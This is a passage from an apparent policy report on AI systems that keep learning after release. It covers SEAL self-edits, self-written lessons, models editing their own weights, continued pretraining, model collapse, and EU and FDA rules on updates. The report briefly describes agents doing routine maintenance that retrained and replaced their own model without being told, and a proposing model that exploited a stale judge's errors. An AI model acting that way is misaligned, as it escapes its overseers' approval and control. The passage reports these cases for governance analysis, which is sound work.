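An outer loop uses these rewards to teach the original model to write better notes. In each round, the model writes five drafts for each of 50 passages, and the program tests every draft three times. For each passage, the program keeps the draft with the best average score and trains the model to write notes like it. If the five drafts average 1, 2, 2, 4 and 3 correct answers out of five, only the fourth enters the training data. This works like a REINFORCE step with a reward of 1 for the best draft and 0 for the others.

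The outer loop trains the model to write notes, and the facts in the 50 passages matter only as practice material. After two rounds, the researchers gave the model new passages, and it wrote notes on them for its own training.

Composer's reward comes from its users' reactions, while SEAL's depends on how well the model performs after an update. Notes that helped an earlier version of the model may not help a later one, so the reward for the same notes can change as the model does. SEAL therefore uses on-policy data.

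### What the scores compare

SEAL's best-known result is an improvement from 33.5% to 47.0% on questions from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions and answers. The model that scored 33.5% had already trained on the passage alone. Zweiger and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with one passage at a time and with 200 passages in a single training run.

| Training before the questions | One passage | 200 passages |
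|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With one passage, almost half of the improvement came from notes that the model could write before any reinforcement learning. Using those notes is ordinary training on synthetic data, meaning data that a model has generated. Reinforcement learning added another 7.3 points. Asking for longer notes also helped, and reinforcement learning then produced a similar gain on top of that.

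In the one-passage test, SEAL's notes beat GPT-4.1's by only about seven of the 974 questions, which is weak evidence that a model writes better notes for itself than a stronger model does. With 200 passages, the lead was larger, at 4.4 points.

In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose training settings instead of writing notes. The experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The model chose which ready-made transformations, such as rotations and reflections, would produce extra examples. It also chose the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and whether to learn from every token or only from the answers.

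Before reinforcement learning, the model chose training settings 40 times, five for each of eight test puzzles, and 20% of those choices led to a correct answer. After SEAL's reinforcement learning on 11 other puzzles, the rate was 72.5%. When the model was shown the examples in its prompt, without any weight update, it solved none of the puzzles. But the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, and with one fixed set of human-designed settings, it solved them all.

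In SEAL's main experiment, people wrote the instruction to list a passage's implications and fixed the training settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) instead had an 8-billion-parameter model write its own instructions for producing notes and choose key settings. Its best accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for a human-written instruction that simply asked for a rewording of the passage. These scores aren't comparable with SEAL's because the researchers used a different model and left the original passage out of the training data.

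The model's instructions also became more alike with each round. Showing it the best and worst earlier instructions raised its accuracy, but could make the new ones even more alike. This loss of variety makes it harder for a model to keep improving its own training, because it has fewer distinct ideas to select from.

### Cost and forgetting

SEAL uses a lot of computation for the amount it teaches. Each test of a draft takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and testing a copy of the model. One round has 750 tests and takes about six hours on two H100 chips. Even if the chips ran at full speed, a round would use about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/200 of the reporting threshold in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty. A limit on computing power would therefore allow SEAL at this scale, and an exemption for adapters would cover the updates that store new facts.

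The model also forgot earlier passages when Zweiger and colleagues updated it on one after another. Its scores on those passages fell gradually but didn't collapse completely. SEAL's reward measured only performance on the current passage, so nothing in the training encouraged the model to keep what it already knew.

A model's own output can reduce forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a model forgets much less if its training also includes text like its original training data, and that the model can generate this text itself. Most of these experiments used a single new task and very small models, with at most 46 million parameters. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026) had a model generate new inputs from a few old examples and record its own answers to them. They then used these records to shrink any weight changes that conflicted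 with the old behaviour, which preserved more of that behaviour than training on the records did.

Both methods complicate the own-output test because the model's output helps determine the update, but is used to keep the model's behaviour the same. A ban on all training signals from a model's own output would prohibit this safeguard as well as the self-improvement the ban was meant to stop.

### Lessons from a model's own games

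SEAL needs a passage and a set of questions with known answers. A deployed model rarely has either, but it accumulates records of what it tried and what happened. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research method for learning from such records without a reward.

The researchers tested it on two text games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. The model isn't told the rules, but after each move the game reports what happened, such as hitting a wall or falling into a hole. The model then reads transcripts of its games and writes general lessons, for example that a certain symbol marks a hole.

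Training moves these lessons from the prompt into the weights. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees the lessons, while the model in training, the student, sees only the game. The student writes a response, and training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where x is the game so far, e is the lessons, y is the student's response, and |y| is its length in tokens. D_KL here compares the student with the teacher at each token. Suppose the student is equally likely to step into a hole or onto safe ice, while the teacher, having read the lesson, steps into the hole only 10% of the time. The difference is 0.51. If training lowers the student's chance of choosing the hole to 20%, the difference falls to 0.04.

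The student then plays more games, writes new lessons and trains again. In Sokoban, a 4-billion-parameter model won 7.5% of games at first and 18.2% with the lessons in its prompt. After the first round of training, it won 21.4% with no lessons in the prompt. Training on raw transcripts instead raised the rate only to 7.8%, so the gain depended on the written lessons. The model improved further in both games with more rounds, and it largely kept its ability to follow unrelated instructions.

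Self-written lessons also worked better than a stronger model's. In Frozen Lake, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 7.3% to 31.1% with its own lessons, but only to 22.7% with lessons from a 4-billion-parameter model. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies may be too difficult for the smaller one. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) reports a similar result with a system in which a separate agent chooses the training data for small models in commercial use. A model trained on its own correct solutions scored 96.9% on a coding test, but only 94.5% when solutions by GPT-4.1 were added to the training data. A ban on training with a model's own output could therefore make updates less effective without making them safer.

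Dong and colleagues present the method as a way to learn from deployment, but they tested it on games, which always give accurate feedback, and not on real users. If customers thanked a model for a booking it got wrong, as in Kongsilp's simulation, the model could write false lessons, and the training would store them as easily as true ones.

### A judge that went stale

SEAL trains a copy of the model to test each draft, which is practical only because the updates are small. Testing a new way to train a language model costs far more. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to other models' design and training. They estimated testing one proposal on a 486-million-parameter model would take about 45 hours on a B200 chip. Reinforcement learning might need 25,600 such tests, which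 would cost more than $16 million.

The researchers instead used another model, GPT-6 Sol, as a judge. It read the results of 100 real experiments and predicted how much each new proposal would help. The researchers measured how often the judge picked the better of two proposals, where random guessing would be right half the time. Early in training, the judge was right 72% of the time. By the end of a longer run, it was right only 37% of the time, so its predictions were pushing the proposing model toward worse proposals.

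The judge stayed the same, but reinforcement learning shifted the proposals towards those it rated highly, including ones it overrated. For example, the judge overrated one change to the training of a small model called NanoChat, and the change did harm when the researchers tried it. By step 64, this change made up 79% of the proposals for NanoChat, up from 30%.

A second version of the judge stayed more reliable, with 61% accuracy at the end of the longer run. From time to time, the researchers ran real experiments on the proposals it rated highest and added the results to its prompt. After the first of these updates, only 8% of the proposals for NanoChat used the harmful change. Testing randomly chosen proposals instead was much less effective, probably because it missed many of the errors that training was about to reinforce. The judge's weights stayed frozen throughout, so these prompt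 updates would not count under the weight-change test.

With the updated judge, the trained model's proposals improved other models more than GPT-6 Sol's proposals did. Still, 39% of the trained model's proposals for standard language models made those models worse. Training with a fixed judge that started with 200 experiments also produced a useful but weaker proposing model by step 96. An outdated judge may therefore do limited damage at first and more as training continues.

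This arrangement is not self-modification in the plain sense, because the proposals change other models. It is closer to what ControlAI wants to prevent by requiring that AIs not improve other AIs. It also bears on Zweiger and colleagues' idea for extending SEAL, in which a model could write its own exam questions and so learn from text that has none. But a model that wrote both the notes and the exam might score well by asking easy questions, so checking it would require some questions it did not write.

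### Editing weights without training data

A newer method needs no training data. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to maths problems and a limited number of test runs. The model wrote short programs to change its weights, while the software blocked gradients and standard training tools. The software tested each edit on hidden problems, and the model then decided whether to keep the edit.

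The model withdrew its edits in five of the first eight such sessions. Its best edit added 0.5 to one group of numbers in every linear-attention layer, and accuracy on 490 new maths problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. Many of the original model's answers had run out of space before reaching a conclusion, and the edit made this less common. The gain therefore came at least partly from finishing more answers, and doesn't show that the model had learned more mathematics.

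Smaller models did worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4-billion-parameter model withdrew edits that had left it unable to solve any problem in its own tests. The 9-billion-parameter model kept a harmful edit, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

Every session in this experiment began with the original weights, so each later edit replaced the earlier one instead of building on it. Fan and colleagues call the method a step towards recursive self-improvement, but the results don't show that an improved model is better at improving itself.

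A follow-up experiment did let edits build on each other. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, had the same 27-billion-parameter model do household tasks in a text simulation and work on its weights between tasks, in sessions they call nights. On the second of four nights, it kept an edit that raised the share of tasks it completed from 41.6% to 45.2%. It started from those improved weights on the next two nights but kept no further edits. Two attempts are too few to rule out further gains, but there was no sign of the process speeding up.

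### Who chooses the content, the settings and the timing

| | SEAL | Online Experiential Learning | Fan and colleagues' self-editing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | An adapter for new facts and the model's skill at writing notes, both lastingly | The model's weights, lastingly | Selected weights, lastingly if the model keeps the edit |
| Who starts the update | The researchers | The researchers, after each batch of games | The researchers start a session, and the model decides whether to keep an edit |
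| Training signal | The model's notes, selected by test scores | The model's lessons from game transcripts | No training, but graded answers guide the edits |
| Measured gain | 33.5% to 47.0% on SQuAD | 7.5% to 21.4% in Sokoban and 7.3% to 31.1% in Frozen Lake | 57.2% to 63.8% on new maths problems |
| Testing before use | Research tests, with no release to users | Research tests, but no selection among checkpoints between rounds | A test on reserved problems before the model decides |

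SEAL differs from ordinary training on synthetic data because its model learns what to write next from how each update affects its score. Writing the data doesn't by itself set these systems apart. SEAL's model already wrote useful notes before reinforcement learning, and any developer could use another model in the same way. An inspector couldn't detect this kind of learning from the notes or the changed weights, and would need to see how the developer calculates the reward.

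Letting models choose their training settings has mattered less so far. In both experiments where they did, human-designed procedures worked better. Developers can also restrict the choices. In the ARC experiment, SEAL's researchers discarded any choice that needed more than 375 training steps.

Human approval of an update depends most directly on the update's timing. The researchers started every round of SEAL and Online Experiential Learning, so they could have reviewed each one. Zweiger and colleagues imagine later models that decide for themselves when to update, even partway through reasoning about a problem. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes experiments in which AI agents doing routine software maintenance sometimes retrained and replaced the model they ran on without being told to. A company that approves a training schedule in advance has at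 least made a decision about its updates, but it can't have approved one it didn't know an agent would make.

Deciding whether to keep an update is a separate power. Fan and colleagues' model chose which edits to keep, although it didn't choose when its sessions began. ControlAI's draft British bill might cover this, because the model determined the method of its own improvement and no person approved the edits. An own-output test that applied only to training data would not cover it, because the edits used no training data.

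## Continued pretraining on new text: new facts or new skills

SEAL and similar systems learn from text they write themselves, but most of what a language model knows comes from text by people, and that knowledge goes out of date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) shows that models get steadily worse at predicting web text the further it postdates their training data. Developers can fix this with continued pretraining on newer text. The gradient steps work the same way whether developers want to teach the model last month's news or make it a better programmer, so a ban that allowed one and forbade the other would need a way to tell them apart.

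### Raising the learning rate and replaying old text

The new text usually comes from a crawl, an automated sweep of public web pages. Developers extract the text, remove duplicates and filter out low-quality pages. They then have to decide how far each training step should move the weights.

In ordinary pretraining, the learning rate rises briefly and then falls along a cosine curve, often to a tenth of its peak:

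$$\eta_s = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi s}{S}\right)$$

where s counts the steps since the peak and S is the total. By the end, the same gradient moves a weight only a tenth as far as it did at the peak, so a model that continued from there would learn slowly. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studied raising the rate again for the new text, which it calls "re-warming".

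A higher learning rate helps the model learn but also makes it forget more. According to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), replaying old text is a simple and widely used remedy for forgetting that often still works.

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested learning-rate changes and replay together. They trained models on one large English dataset, then raised and lowered the learning rate again while training on either another English dataset or German text. Text replayed from the first dataset made up 5% of the second stage for English and 25% for German. At 405 million parameters, the updated models matched models trained from scratch on both datasets in final loss and average benchmark scores. A 10-billion-parameter model also did so after the English update, the only update they tested at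 that size.

The savings grow with each update. If a developer adds five datasets of equal size one at a time and retrains from scratch each time, it processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 datasets' worth of text. With continued pretraining, it processes five, plus the replayed text.

### Eleven years of web text, one month at a time

Ibrahim and colleagues updated each model once, but a product needs many updates in a row. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, built a benchmark for repeated updates from 114 monthly collections of web pages, dating from May 2013 to July 2024, in the free archive Common Crawl. In their main experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on further text divided equally among the other 113.

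The researchers varied how much of each month's training used new text. If month t has a budget of B tokens and a share α goes to new text, each earlier month supplies

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)B}{t-1}$$

In the larger runs, B was about 2.9 billion tokens. With α = ½, month 101 would use 1.46 billion new tokens and 14.6 million from each of the 100 earlier months. Giving every month an equal share would leave 29 million new tokens, so the model would learn very little from recent text. Equal shares limited forgetting the most, but using half new and half old text was the better compromise on general web text.

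The half-and-half mixture, combined with a peak learning rate that fell from month to month, performed about as well on that text as a series of seven models trained from scratch roughly two years apart. The seven models required 2.6 times as much computation, using 1.16 trillion tokens in total compared with 440 billion. Models updated without replay forgot much of the older web text.

Replay improved predictions of mathematics answers and of the documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library, but worsened predictions for the programming site Stack Overflow and for PyTorch, a newer library. Much of the replayed text was out of date or older than PyTorch, which made those predictions worse.

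General skills barely changed. Averaged over 22 fixed tests, the model trained only on data from May 2013 scored 48.5, the best continually updated model scored 50.1, and a model trained from scratch on all the months scored 50.6, so more than a decade of new web pages added at most about two points. These were small models, but the result suggests that an update can make a model much more current without making it much more capable.

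### Six models updated past their cutoffs

The closest test of a knowledge refresh so far uses models that developers had already released. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages that Common Crawl had collected after each model's cutoff, the date when its training data ended. They then asked the models questions drawn from daily news and ran 13 standard tests of skills such as arithmetic and common-sense reasoning.

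Five of the six models improved on events after their cutoffs. The average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model's average score on the 13 skill tests stayed within 0.01 of its original average.

Five models also improved on events before their cutoffs, even though the researchers had not deliberately replayed any old data. Only 30% to 40% of the addresses in each crawl were new. Earlier crawls had already visited the rest, so each crawl contained a good deal of old material.

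The averages don't show how many individual answers changed. On true-or-false questions about later events, one 7-billion-parameter model corrected 25.3% of its answers but got wrong another 13.1% that it had previously got right. Across all the experiments, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. A company that tests only the average could release an update that makes thousands of answers its customers rely on wrong.

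The order of the training text may also affect how easily a model takes in the next update. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained models on invented biographies, either in date order or shuffled. The models trained in date order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new fact, but did poorly on facts from earlier years. Rolling updates present text roughly in date order, so later updates might need fewer training steps without the model improving at any other skill.

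A refresh can be small enough to fall below a limit on computing power. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the 6 billion tokens that Öncel and colleagues selected takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one thirty-fifth of the reporting threshold in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters could train on about 16 billion tokens before its developer had to report the run, and about 160 billion before the treaty would ban it. A full month of Li and colleagues' web text contains 100 to 500 billion tokens. But Öncel and colleagues found that 40 billion tokens chosen less strictly taught most models little more than the best 6 billion did, so a developer could stay within the limit by choosing pages carefully.

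### Fresh data in new models

The largest developers collect new text for each model, but their public documents don't show that they keep updating the same weights. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Some of the model's data dates from as late as August 2026, a month before its release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) describes that earlier model in the same way. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists no earlier model as the starting point and covers data up to July 2026, the month of the model's release.

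The European Commission's template for these summaries includes a question about whether a model is "continuously trained on new or dynamic data", which neither company answers for these models. AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026), an assessment by an Irish research group, found that OpenAI's summary for that model also leaves it unanswered.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use customers' conversations. OpenAI says it did not train GPT-6 Astra on interactions with that model, but may have used conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, depending on users' settings. Business customers' data are excluded from training by default, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions when users send feedback or allow it to use their data, and may also use its employees' work with unreleased models. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent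 model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that since September 2025, Anthropic's users have had to opt out rather than opt in.

Less is known about Chinese developers. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that MiniMax was the only Chinese developer whose summary AIAL could find. But some have continued training existing models. DeepSeek trained its V2 model on a further 6 trillion tokens, with 30% replay, according to Ibrahim and colleagues.

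A weight-change test would not cover training a new model from scratch on customers' conversations, just as it would not cover Grok 4.5's training.

### Composer 2 and latent coding ability

DeepSeek's extra training greatly improved its model's coding, so continued pretraining can add skills as well as facts. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor aimed to improve its model's "knowledge and latent coding ability" through continued pretraining before reinforcement learning.

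Cursor continued training Kimi K2.5 on a large mixture of text, mostly code. It did most of this training on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 256,000 so the model could work with longer material, and finished with a short stage on specific coding tasks. "New text" is too loose a description of this process, because training on longer sequences can teach a model to use more context even if the text contains no new facts.

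On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. That gain includes the effect of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the new text contributed. In a separate experiment that gives better evidence, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting Cursor's code also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning.

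Better prediction of code could mean that the model knew more libraries or that it had become better at following a program's logic. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two, and Cursor had no reason to, since both help a coding agent.

### Measuring a refresh

An evaluator could test an update with two sets of questions. The first would ask about events after the old cutoff. The second would be a fixed test of skills in which each question includes every fact needed to answer it. An update would count as a refresh if the first score rose clearly and the second hardly changed.

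Here is an invented example. A regulator requires a gain of at least 10 percentage points on recent events and allows a change of at most 2 points in skills. A company tries two updates to the same model:

| Invented scores | Recent events | Fixed skill test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 60% | |
| After training on news | 65% | 61% | Passes both |
| After training on news and worked programming exercises | 65% | 68% | Passes on events, fails on skills |

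With 5,000 skill questions, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of 2 points, so the 8-point gain from the exercises would be clear.

The skill questions would have to stay secret, because a model that has read the answers looks more skilled even though it has only learned facts. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on one coding benchmark after finding that leading models could reproduce the answers from memory.

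The events questions can mislead in the opposite direction. Öncel and colleagues also asked about news published after the last page the models were trained on. Five of six models still improved, by 0.028 on average. Some of the gain on recent events must therefore come from something more general, such as better background knowledge or greater skill at answering news questions. An evaluator could include questions like these as a control.

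A developer could also change the balance between new facts and new skills by changing the learning rate instead of the text. When Öncel and colleagues trained one small model at different learning rates, its recall of news was best at 0.00003 and much worse at 0.0003, where its skill scores were still rising. They tested only one model across the full range of rates, but the result suggests that a regulator can't classify an update just by inspecting the data.

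Updating a chatbot usually involves more than training on new text. Öncel and colleagues recommend updating the base model and then repeating the training that turns it into an assistant. The evaluator should test the finished assistant, because the repeated stages may change its skills or behaviour.

### When a fact is a capability

The objection to this measure is that learning some facts gives a model new capabilities. A model that reads about a newly discovered software flaw may be able to attack computers that it couldn't attack before, even if its reasoning is no better. Reading a paper on a cheaper way to train neural networks could make the model more useful for AI research. A fixed skill test written before either discovery would probably show no change.

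One reply is that a model doesn't need new weights to use a new fact. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. Composer 2, for example, can search the web. If an old model can do the same task after reading the paper, banning the update achieves little, and a regulator worried about the paper would also have to restrict what the model can look up.

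But retrieval doesn't fully replace training. Öncel and colleagues cite research by the creators of their news questions, who found that models' accuracy declined over time even when they could retrieve articles. A model may also fail to search for a method that wasn't in its training data, or a task may require more papers than fit in its prompt.

An evaluator can measure how much this matters by giving the old and updated models the same documents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old model solves 10 of 100 tasks that depend on a new technique, and the updated model solves 58. With the relevant papers in the prompt, the old model solves 55 and the updated one 60. Retrieval could supply 45 of the 48 points gained from the update, so the update mainly reduces the need to look things up. If the old model solved only 20 with the papers, the update would have added an ability that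 retrieval could not. A capability-gain test should therefore include tasks based on recent technical literature and let the models use their normal tools.

### Earlier outputs in new web text

Web crawls also collect chatbot answers that people have posted, including answers from other companies' models. A developer that has a model write training data at least knows which text the model wrote.

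The main worry is model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as a decline in performance as successive models train on more and more generated data. Rare patterns tend to disappear first. Suppose an unusual phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 sentences. The chance that the phrase never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear and the next model trains only on those sentences, that model can't learn the phrase, and neither can any model trained only on its output.

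Keeping the old data changes the result. Suppose each model estimates an average from a batch of data, and sampling error contributes an expected squared error of R. If each new batch replaces the old one, every generation adds another R, so the error grows without limit. If the batches accumulate, each new one is a smaller share of the total, and the error approaches

$$R\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}R \approx 1.64R$$

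*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves a looser upper limit of about 2.64 times the first model's error in the statistical setting it studies.

Researchers disagree about how much accumulating data protects against collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that it only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This result could hold even if the model's error stays within a limit, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

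Real crawls also bring in new human writing. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) finds that collapse can be avoided in a simple model that estimates a bell curve, even when nobody can tell the fresh human data from the generated data. The situation may be more complicated when companies' models learn from one another. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), collapse can depend on which models learn from which others, and plenty of human data may not protect a model that also learns from a group training mainly on one another's outputs.

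Öncel and colleagues trained their models on web pages from March 2024 to June 2025, when chatbots were already in wide use, and most of the models still improved. This shows that ordinary web text from those years was still useful, but one round of training on carefully filtered pages can't rule out gradual damage over many rounds.

The five facts for the three projects are:

| | TiC-LM | Öncel and colleagues' models | Composer 2's continued pretraining |
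|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights, lastingly | The model's weights or an adapter, lastingly | Kimi K2.5's weights, lastingly |
| Who starts the update | The researchers, for each month of text | The researchers | Cursor |
| Training signal | The next token in web pages, some perhaps written by AI | The next token in educational web pages, some perhaps written by AI | The next token in text that is mostly code |
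| Measured gain | From 48.5 to at most 50.1 on fixed tests | 0.043 on later events, with average skills within 0.01 | From 36.0 to 61.3 on CursorBench, including reinforcement learning |
| Testing before use | Research benchmarks | Research benchmarks | Coding benchmarks after reinforcement learning |

A strict own-output test would be very hard to apply to any of them. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* notes that reliably detecting generated text remains unsolved, so a developer that trains on recent web pages can't prove that those pages contain none of its model's output. The test could instead cover only outputs that a developer knowingly collects, such as logged conversations.

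## European and American rules for products that keep learning

Regulators in Europe and the United States already oversee products that learn after release, and they haven't banned the learning. Under the definition in Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The rules mostly concern which updates need a new assessment and who has to carry it out.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

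The AI Act's strictest product rules apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in products such as medical devices, and AI for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Spam filters, ad rankers and coding assistants usually fall outside both groups. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

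Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention weights, so a full retraining may not count as substantial, and a new use may count even if the weights stay the same.

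CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds video analysis. These changes are probably a substantial modification. Retraining the system on the past year's applications is harder to classify, because its accuracy may change differently for different demographic groups. The retailer could also change the system's risks by lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, without changing any code or training data.

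Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn, or to its performance, is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that time. CERRE reads this exception as potentially covering online learning from users, as long as the changes stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

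Suppose the provider of the hiring system plans to retrain it every month and limits the difference between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women to 3 percentage points. An update that produces a 2-point difference stays within the plan, but one that produces a 5-point difference falls outside it and may require a new assessment.

The Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan has to be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. A provider could try to describe its future changes so broadly that almost any update would fit. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

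Article 15(4) requires providers to develop high-risk systems that keep learning in a way that eliminates, or reduces as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Providers must also take measures against any such feedback loops. The retailer, which learns only about the people it hires, could shortlist some applicants at random to check the hiring system's assessments. Like the own-output test, Article 15(4) concerns how a system affects its own training data, but it requires providers to control the effect and doesn't prohibit the training.

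The high-risk obligations don't apply yet because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Nobody yet knows how well the exception for planned learning will work in practice.

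### One-third of the original compute

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test for which models count as general-purpose: training used more than 10²³ FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets this test but can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

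Many companies fine-tune models that other companies developed. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission considers such a company to be the provider of a general-purpose model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes a significant change when

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

where C is the computation used in training. For DeepSeek-R1, which took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴. This is 13 times the amount above which the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty would ban a post-training run.

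If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. Most fine-tuning falls below the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that exceeds it takes on a provider's obligations, but only for its own modification.

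According to the law firm summary *EU Commission* (Orrick, 2025), the original provider's later training never creates a new model under the guidelines. This training is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release, and the one-third threshold doesn't apply. OpenAI could therefore update a chatbot every week for years without creating a new model, while another company that did the same training might become a provider.

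This difference makes sense as a way of assigning responsibility, because the original provider must already keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, continue to assess and reduce that risk.

The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They allow for revision, but in June 2026 CERRE still cited the July 2025 version.

The European Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Computation is also a poor measure of changes in behaviour. Training the misaligned adapter in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* took roughly 1/300,000 of the computation set as the threshold for DeepSeek-R1.

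The Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied alternative ways to decide when a modified model counts as new. One compares the capability profiles of the original and modified models, and another compares their answers to individual questions. The second could detect changes that don't show up in averages, such as the answers that Öncel and colleagues' models gained and lost.

Companies often test an updated model on some of their users, as Cursor did with Composer. The EU AI Act exempts research and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, and CERRE finds it unclear how this rule applies to such tests. Cursor's Tab model would be especially hard to classify, because releasing each version is part of its training.

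Modifying a model purely for internal use generally doesn't create a provider's obligations if the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so an AI company probably couldn't rely on it to let its most powerful research agent learn internally from the agent's own work.

### From locked algorithms to change control plans

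American regulators first dealt with this problem in medical devices. MedDeviceGuide's *AI/ML Medical Device Regulatory Guide* distinguishes "locked" algorithms, whose weights stay fixed after release, from "adaptive" ones, which change as they receive new data in use.

Manufacturers normally need new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If every retraining counted as such a change, a manufacturer that retrained its model monthly would have to file a new submission every month.

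A locked model can still become less accurate as patients and equipment change. Gradual deterioration is also easy to miss. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it, because a slow decline isn't a reportable event.

In April 2019, the FDA proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in a "predetermined change control plan" when they first apply for authorisation. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. A manufacturer can now make a change without a new submission if it follows a plan that the FDA has authorised. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) set out what a plan for an AI device should contain, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

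Under the 2024 text, a plan has three parts:

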